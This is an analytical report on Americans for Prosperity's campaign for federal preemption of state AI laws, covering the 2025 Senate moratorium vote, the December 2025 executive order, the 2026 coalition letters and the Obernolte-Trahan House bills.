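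Seventeen Republican governors, including those of Georgia, Utah, Tennessee and Arkansas, wrote to the Senate that they could not support a provision that took away their power to protect their citizens. Venzke (2025), writing to senators for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quoted their request to let states be "laboratories of democracy". AFP had made the same kind of federalist objection the year before, against federal bills on AI in elections. Supporters replied that AI crosses state lines and that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce. This shows that Congress may act, which the governors mostly did not dispute, but not that it should block state laws before passing its own.

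Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee (not the Blackburn who co-wrote AFP's 2024 testimony) was willing to override state laws eventually, but she wanted Congress to pass a federal law first because it had so far failed to set national standards for AI. At a hearing in May, she said there could be no moratorium until Congress had passed "something that is federally preemptive". AFP and Cruz wanted the moratorium to come before the federal law.

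In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn (2025) gave Tennessee's ELVIS Act as her main example. The 2024 law protects musicians and other people from AI copies of their voice and likeness, and Congress had passed no equivalent. She also cited an Arkansas law against AI-generated sexual images of real people and a North Dakota law against stalking with robots and drones.

Recent experience in Congress supported her side. Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, had served in the House when members were introducing their first bills on generative AI. He told Axios that several narrow bills had strong support from both parties until House majority leaders made it known that they would block every AI bill. Jackson conceded that differing state laws could be hard on small companies, but he thought the alternative to a patchwork was "the overwhelming likelihood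 of nothing".

Conservatives also drew opposite conclusions from uncertainty about AI. AFP wanted lawmakers to hold back because nobody yet knew how the technology would develop. Greene argued that it was dangerous to restrict the states for ten years when nobody knew what AI could do by then. Her argument is the better one against a fixed ten-year bar, because Congress would have to pass a new law to end the moratorium early, while a state can usually respond to a new problem in its next session.

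### The five-year compromise and the vote

Republicans had 53 senators, so if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republican votes would be enough. By late June, Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri had come out against the moratorium. Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to be free to innovate, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought a decade "might be a little long".

On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the pause to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on child safety. But to be exempt, a law could not place an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. A coalition of more than 130 organisations objected that many of these laws burden AI by design, because states wrote them to deal with problems AI had created. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI safeguards, thought even the ELVIS Act might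 fail the test. Both objections appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of criticism that accompanied Cantwell's amendment to delete the provision.

The critics were too sure of the outcome, because a court could have found that a ban on copying a singer's voice burdens AI, but not disproportionately. Still, nobody could know until the courts ruled, and companies would have had a new argument against almost any state law. A compromise that might suspend her own state's law was a bad deal for Blackburn.

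She abandoned the compromise on the night of June 30 and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision. The Senate agreed the next morning by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) recorded that Cruz voted to delete his own text. The margin therefore exaggerates the opposition. The White House and the Republican leaders of both chambers had supported the moratorium until the final days, and once the compromise had collapsed, its supporters had little reason to go on record for a measure that was going to lose. Later that day Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie to pass the rest of the bill.

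### AFP's part

AFP publicly backed the moratorium. In late June, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee included a short statement from AFP in a collection of endorsements, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. AFP warned that a patchwork of state laws would "crush startups" and said the moratorium "hits pause on that chaos". The committee gave no date or link for the statement, though its ampersands and exclamation mark suggest a social media post. AFP repeated the general case for a pause but did not discuss the ten-year term or the broadband money.

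Americans for Prosperity (AFP) campaigned much harder for the bill as a whole than for the moratorium, and for other reasons. In *AFP Issues Key Vote Alert* (2025), published on May 21, AFP's chief government affairs officer, Brent Gardner, urged House members to vote yes, citing tax cuts, lower spending, energy and border security. On June 28, AFP sent senators two letters, one on opening debate and one on passing the bill. In the second, *Key Vote Alert* (2025), AFP warned that taxes would rise by $4.6 trillion over a decade if the 2017 cuts expired. Neither the May alert nor the two letters mention AI.

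The moratorium was in the bill on both dates, so AFP was in effect asking for votes for it too. But AFP's support for the bill did not depend on the moratorium. After the Senate removed it and passed the bill, Gardner thanked the Republican leaders in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Lauds Passage of Tax Package through U.S. Senate* and did not mention the removal. The same day, AFP asked the House to accept the Senate's version quickly in *AFP Issues Key Vote Alert, Urges House to Quickly Concur with Senate* (2025).

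Advocacy groups could also press senators on the AI provision alone. The ACLU, which opposed the moratorium, did this when Venzke told senators that the group would score their votes on an amendment by Cantwell and Ed Markey to remove it. AFP's two letters to the Senate covered only opening debate and final passage, so a senator could vote to delete the moratorium and still do everything the letters asked.

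AFP lobbied Congress on AI that spring. Americans for Prosperity's *Lobbying Report* (2025), which Gardner signed on July 17, covers April to June and lists 18 issue areas. The science and technology entry concerns "AI interstate commerce" and a "50-state patchwork of regulations". AFP reported contacting the House and the Senate on the issue. It named five lobbyists, including Gardner and Faith Burns, who had co-written the March comment, compared with 15 for the budget and 14 for taxes.

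The AI entry plainly means that AFP was trying to keep companies out of a patchwork, although its garbled wording literally describes AFP as putting them into one. It probably refers to the moratorium, since that was the main proposal before Congress for stopping state AI laws, but AFP did not name H.R. 1 there. Where it did name the bill, it described the subject as the "fiscal cliff and budget reconciliation". Lobbying reports don't give the number of meetings or the spending on each issue, so five names could mean three months of steady work or a few conversations. Americans for Prosperity's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for July to September lists no lobbying on AI.

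AFP's much larger figures are for its tax campaign. DeSmog quoted AFP's claim that the $20 million campaign for the bill had included more than 1,500 meetings with lawmakers and nearly 500,000 doors knocked. AFP itself reported the meetings as part of "Protect Prosperity", its campaign to extend the 2017 tax cuts, and said that 135 meetings on Capitol Hill in June were to support tax reform. The total is also approximate, because AFP gave it as more than 1,500 in one release on July 1 and more than 1,000 in another. AFP's lobbyists may have raised AI at some of these meetings, but the figures are not evidence of AI lobbying.

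James Czerniawski, the analyst most closely associated with AFP's AI policy, left for the Consumer Choice Center, another advocacy group, and started there on July 1, the day the Senate voted to remove the moratorium. He had testified for AFP on a Texas AI bill in March, and the last item on his AFP page, *American Energy Dominance and AI Energy Demands* (2025), is from May 15. On July 4, in the Washington Examiner article *An important new AI battle is just beginning* (2025), he called the removal a mistake and asked Congress to pass a federal law preempting state rules on AI models. He signed the article for his new employer, so it is not evidence of how AFP reacted to the defeat.

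## AFP's campaign for federal preemption after the defeat

Three weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, on which AFP had commented in March. Brent Gardner praised the plan on AFP's behalf the same day in *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* (2025). He welcomed the removal of regulatory obstacles and the support for open-source models, and asked Congress to "codify these efforts".

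Gardner gave infrastructure permits and wider use of AI as examples, and did not ask for a moratorium or mention state laws. But the administration had put a warning about "states with burdensome AI regulations" into the plan, as the Center for American Progress noted, so a law based on the plan could have put some pressure on the states.

AFP returned to the moratorium in September, after the Justice Department asked for examples of state laws that harm the national economy or interstate commerce. In its September 15 reply, *Comment on Request for Information on State Laws Having Significant Adverse Effects* (2025), AFP said it had analysed over a thousand state bills and saw "an urgent need for a moratorium on AI-related legislation at the state level". Its March comment had not made clear whose rules it wanted to pause. The only example in the September comment was a type of bill on chatbots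 and children whose vague wording might also cover video games. The complaint about drafting is fair, but a legislature can fix the problem with a better definition.

Americans for Prosperity's policy book from the same month, *AFP's Roadmap to Unleash America's Full Potential* (2025), recommended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may build new products without first getting a regulator's approval. It also called for a federal privacy law, but not for an AI moratorium.

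On October 27 Mario Ottero, AFP's emerging technology analyst, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting comments on regulatory reform for AI. In Americans for Prosperity's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ottero asked for a "temporary federal moratorium" on new AI rules until the country had a national framework. He named no existing federal regulation to repeal. He was also wary of the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make American chipmakers fill domestic orders for advanced processors before foreign ones.

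### The claim about state authority

Ottero wrote that a moratorium "would not infringe upon state authority" but would provide "a coordinated baseline". In the ordinary sense of the words, the first claim is wrong. A state that can now make a lender explain an automated refusal would lose authority if a moratorium stopped it from doing so. The claim would be true of a moratorium that bound only federal agencies, but Ottero was proposing a remedy for more than 1,000 state bills.

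A lawyer could defend the narrower claim that a state has no constitutional right to regulate what Congress has validly preempted under its power over interstate commerce. But whether preemption is valid depends on how Congress writes the law. In *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order state legislatures to refrain from passing laws. Congress may instead give private companies a right to operate free of certain state rules, as it did for airlines in 1978, and it could probably write an AI moratorium in that form. A literal ban on state "legislation", the word AFP used in September, would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

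"Baseline" is also the wrong word, because a moratorium would have limited state rules without setting a federal minimum. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, explains in *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws* that federal standards generally set a minimum and let states add stronger protections. It also points out that no federal law governs the development or use of AI.

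AFP's September comment deferred more to the states on other issues. It acknowledged that federal intervention "may not always be proper". It wanted the federal government to "encourage, but not require" a more flexible standard for building codes, and federal agencies to advise the states on occupational licences. It did not ask for a moratorium on state rules for factory-built homes, even though it wrote that those rules directly affect interstate commerce. That weakens the argument AFP could make that AI is different because it crosses state lines.

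State legislators and civil society groups answered the same Justice Department request in a letter published by EPIC (2025). They called state policymaking "the backbone of federalism" and cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. The amendment supports the argument that states don't need federal permission to pass AI laws, but it does not prevent Congress from overriding those laws under its power over interstate commerce.

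### The executive order of December 2025

That autumn, Congress did not pass the moratorium AFP wanted. According to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), a House Republican leader suggested adding one to the annual defence bill, and then a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked. Opposition, including from Republican state leaders, delayed the order for a few weeks. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) dates the leak to November 20 and the signing to December 11.

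Trump told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the "non-deployment" portion of BEAD broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Commerce Department was to list objectionable state laws, and other agencies were to look for grants they could withhold.

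The executive order did not cancel any state law. EPI expected the threat of lawsuits and lost funding to discourage states from regulating AI anyway, and objected that the order did not properly define AI. EPI also understood the order to spare laws on child safety, data centers and states' own purchases of AI. The Center for American Progress disagreed in *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, arguing that the order did not deliver the promised exemptions for child safety and data centers. The Center has the better reading, because Trump applied the exemptions to the federal law he wanted his advisers to propose, not to the task force's lawsuits.

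AFP seems not to have commented on the order. Its technology page lists an article on electricity from the day after the signing and an item on AI exports from the following week, but nothing on the order. James Czerniawski, AFP's former AI analyst, objected to letting "four politically homogenous states" set standards for all 50 in *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework*, published by his new employer, the Consumer Choice Center, which applauded the order.

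AFP's silence would fit its older view that Congress should set AI policy. But the silence is weak evidence that AFP disapproved, because the next month it praised Trump's "foresight" on AI.

### AFP in the state capitals

AFP was also lobbying states while it asked the federal government to restrain them. AFP's Texas director, Genevieve Collins, and Czerniawski signed a coalition letter against the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The signers warned of a "restrictive, blue-state model", according to R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*. Czerniawski (2025) then testified on a rewritten version, HB 149, in March 2025, and pointed out that Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin had just vetoed a bill similar to the original Texas bill. Texas enacted HB 149 that June.

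AFP gave state lawmakers a list of bills to pass in Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026), published on January 14:

- The Right to Compute Act makes a government prove that it has a legitimate interest before it regulates any form of computation. AFP had supported this bill, and Montana had passed it.
- Sandbox laws would do in the states what AFP had asked Washington to do in March 2025. Utah already runs a sandbox through its Office of Regulatory Relief.
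- Idaho's SB 1067 would stop state and local authorities there from restricting how people build, train or use AI.
- The AI Tax Non-Discrimination Act would forbid special taxes on AI. No state had enacted it.

The Idaho bill is in effect a self-imposed state moratorium, and it avoids the federalism objection because Idaho's own legislators would decide. AFP was evidently more concerned about the burden of state AI laws than about their lack of uniformity. The list includes Montana's law, which increases the differences between states but does not add to companies' compliance costs.

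The same day, Ottero published *Evaluating AI Policy Proposals*, an Americans for Prosperity guide to judging AI bills. He asked policymakers to define the problem, check whether existing law already covers it, make sure that government can enforce the new rule, protect innovation, use clear definitions and respond to "demonstrated, real-world risks rather than speculative ones". He also observed that states compete for talent and investment, which is an argument for leaving bad state laws in place and letting them drive business away. But that competition fails when a company that leaves a large state must still follow its rules to sell there.

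AFP took two other positions on technology that winter. On January 15 it agreed with Trump that data centers should pay their own way, a question it had left open in March 2025. In February it joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and a software trade association in opposing age verification mandates.

### The January 2026 letter

On January 28, 2026, AFP and 42 other signatories asked Congress for an approach that "temporarily preempts certain state laws and regulations" specific to AI, but they no longer used the word "moratorium." In AFP's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), the signers stressed that they did not want to leave AI unregulated, and that it would remain subject to existing laws and federal agencies while Congress wrote a national framework.

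The new request sounds much narrower than the House moratorium. The signers limited it to laws "specific to" AI, which apparently left ordinary fraud and discrimination laws alone, and the word "certain" implied that some AI laws would survive too. But they did not list the laws to be preempted or give a test for choosing them, and they did not exempt child safety laws. A senator from Tennessee could not have learned from the letter whether the ELVIS Act was safe, and that same uncertainty had defeated the June 2025 compromise.

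They also gave no end date. They called the preemption "time-limited" but tied it to the time Congress needed to write a framework. With a fixed end date, state laws would come back into force even if Congress had done nothing. Preemption that lasted until Congress passed a framework, as in Ottero's October proposal, would continue for as long as Congress failed to pass one.

Ottero had asked for a pause on *new* regulations. The coalition's January request was broader in that its wording could also cover laws already in force, such as California's SB 53.

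| Proposal | Whose rules pause | Which laws | For how long | What replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP's comment, March 2025 | Unclear, but probably the states' | No list, and no definition of AI | No term given | Existing law, then a policy worked out with Congress |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | State and local governments' | Laws regulating AI or automated decision systems, with exceptions | Ten years | No new federal rules |
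| AFP's comment, October 2025 | The states', judging by context | New AI-related regulations | Until a national framework exists | A "consistent national framework", not described |
| Coalition letter, January 2026 | The states' | "Certain" laws specific to AI, not listed | "Time-limited", with no date | Existing laws and agencies, then a framework from Congress |

The signers described preemption as a way to get "a single, predictable standard", but preemption alone would not supply one. Until Congress acted, AI companies would still face 50 different sets of general state laws on negligence and consumer protection. The signers also argued that companies pass compliance costs on to consumers, but they offered no figures.

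Two weeks before the letter, AFP had told state lawmakers to define problems clearly and avoid ambiguous terms, but its own proposal did neither. Vagueness is normal in a coalition letter, since it helps 43 signatories agree, and legislators could have filled in the details.

### Who signed

Gardner's name comes first. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* says AFP "spearheaded" the effort. Because this account comes from another signatory, it is good evidence that AFP organised the coalition.

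Three of the 43 belong to the Koch network: AFP itself, the LIBRE Initiative, which works with Hispanic Americans, and Concerned Veterans for America. NetChoice, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) are technology trade associations, and the Insights Association represents the market research industry. Eleven are state think tanks, including the Mackinac Center in Michigan, the Goldwater Institute in Arizona and the John Locke Foundation in North Carolina.

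The other 25 are mostly national think tanks and advocacy groups on the right. They include the R Street Institute, whose Adam Thierer had first proposed an AI moratorium; Americans for Tax Reform; and the Abundance Institute, the ally AFP had deferred to on AI in its 2025 prospectus. Czerniawski signed for the Consumer Choice Center. The signers did not disclose their funding, so it is unclear from the list how many of the other 40 receive Koch money, and their agreement with AFP is not evidence that they do.

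The state think tanks were useful allies because they could answer the charge that preemption came from Washington and Silicon Valley. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Heritage Foundation did not sign, and no one signed as a governor or state legislator, so the coalition had not recruited the conservative officials who had opposed the moratorium the year before.

### The White House framework and the March letter

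On March 20, 2026, the White House published its proposals for a federal law. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would lose the power to regulate AI development or to penalise developers when other people misuse their models. They would keep general laws protecting children and consumers, control over zoning, and rules for their own use of AI.

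Four days later AFP was again the first to sign a letter to Congress. Of the 32 signatories, 28 had also signed the January letter. They urged Congress to adopt the president's framework and accepted that states have "an important role" in protecting children and consumers and preventing fraud (Independent Women, 2026). This was the clearest concession to the states in any of AFP's requests since the defeat.

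The letter does not contain the words "temporary" or "preemption". In January AFP had presented preemption as a way to give Congress time to think, but by March it was endorsing specific limits on the states without mentioning an expiry date. The signers also blamed a "fear-based narrative pushed by activists" for state legislation, which does not explain why Republican legislators were writing such laws too.

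EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The word "undue" also caused the same problem as it had in the Blackburn-Cruz compromise, since nobody could know which state laws would survive until the courts ruled.

### The House bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, supplied many of the details that AFP's coalition had left out. On June 4 they released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules on transparency and audits with preemption (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The preemption would last three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

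NetChoice, one of AFP's co-signers, welcomed the draft as a national standard. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. AFP does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft or the bill that followed it.

Congress was now offering something in exchange for state laws, but opponents argued that it was too little. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”*, Ben Winters predicted a "weak and convoluted" system that would leave AI companies free to do as they liked while often stopping states from protecting their residents. EPI had argued in December that a national framework is an improvement only if its requirements are demanding.

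A three-year pause is far better than a ten-year one, but AI has been changing so quickly that rules written in 2026 could be badly out of date by 2029, and states could not fill the gaps in the meantime. Supporters can answer that a federal law with real duties, even modest ones, would protect people in the many states that have no AI safety law.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require the largest developers of advanced models to publish information about the models, manage their risks, submit to independent audits and report incidents, with duties that vary by size. States could not place new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. They would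 keep generally applicable law, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchases (Section 9(b) and its savings clauses, as Broadband Breakfast summarises them).

Under this division, Colorado could probably still make a lender explain an automated refusal, but no state could require stricter safety audits of frontier models. The strongest case for preemption rests on a similar distinction between building and using AI. One weakness of the division is that many companies do both. If courts treated such a company as a "developer" in everything it did, the exceptions would protect much less than they seem to.

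### States and the federal government in late 2026

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including many by Republicans, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). They had moved from broad laws to narrower ones on chatbots, employment and catastrophic risk. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill requiring developers of large advanced models to hire independent auditors, and it was awaiting the governor's signature in mid-June. AFP had correctly predicted that states would produce more and more legislation, but the shift to narrower bills shows that states can correct their own excesses, which weakens the case for a pause.

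The same article reported no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to sue a state. By then, though, the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Colorado then replaced the law, so the case set no precedent that could be used against other states.

The Federal Trade Commission also took up the question. In a 2–0 vote on July 1, its members agreed to invite public comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Courts recognise implied preemption, but the state law must conflict with a federal law or binding regulation, not just a policy statement.

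By the start of December 2026, Congress had not preempted state AI laws. CCIA, another of AFP's co-signers, was still arguing for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But Democrats will control the House from January, and on November 19 Trahan called for rewriting the FRONTIER Act around "floor preemption", in which federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Under that approach, California could still go further than Congress and its rules could still become the national standard, which AFP has been trying to prevent.
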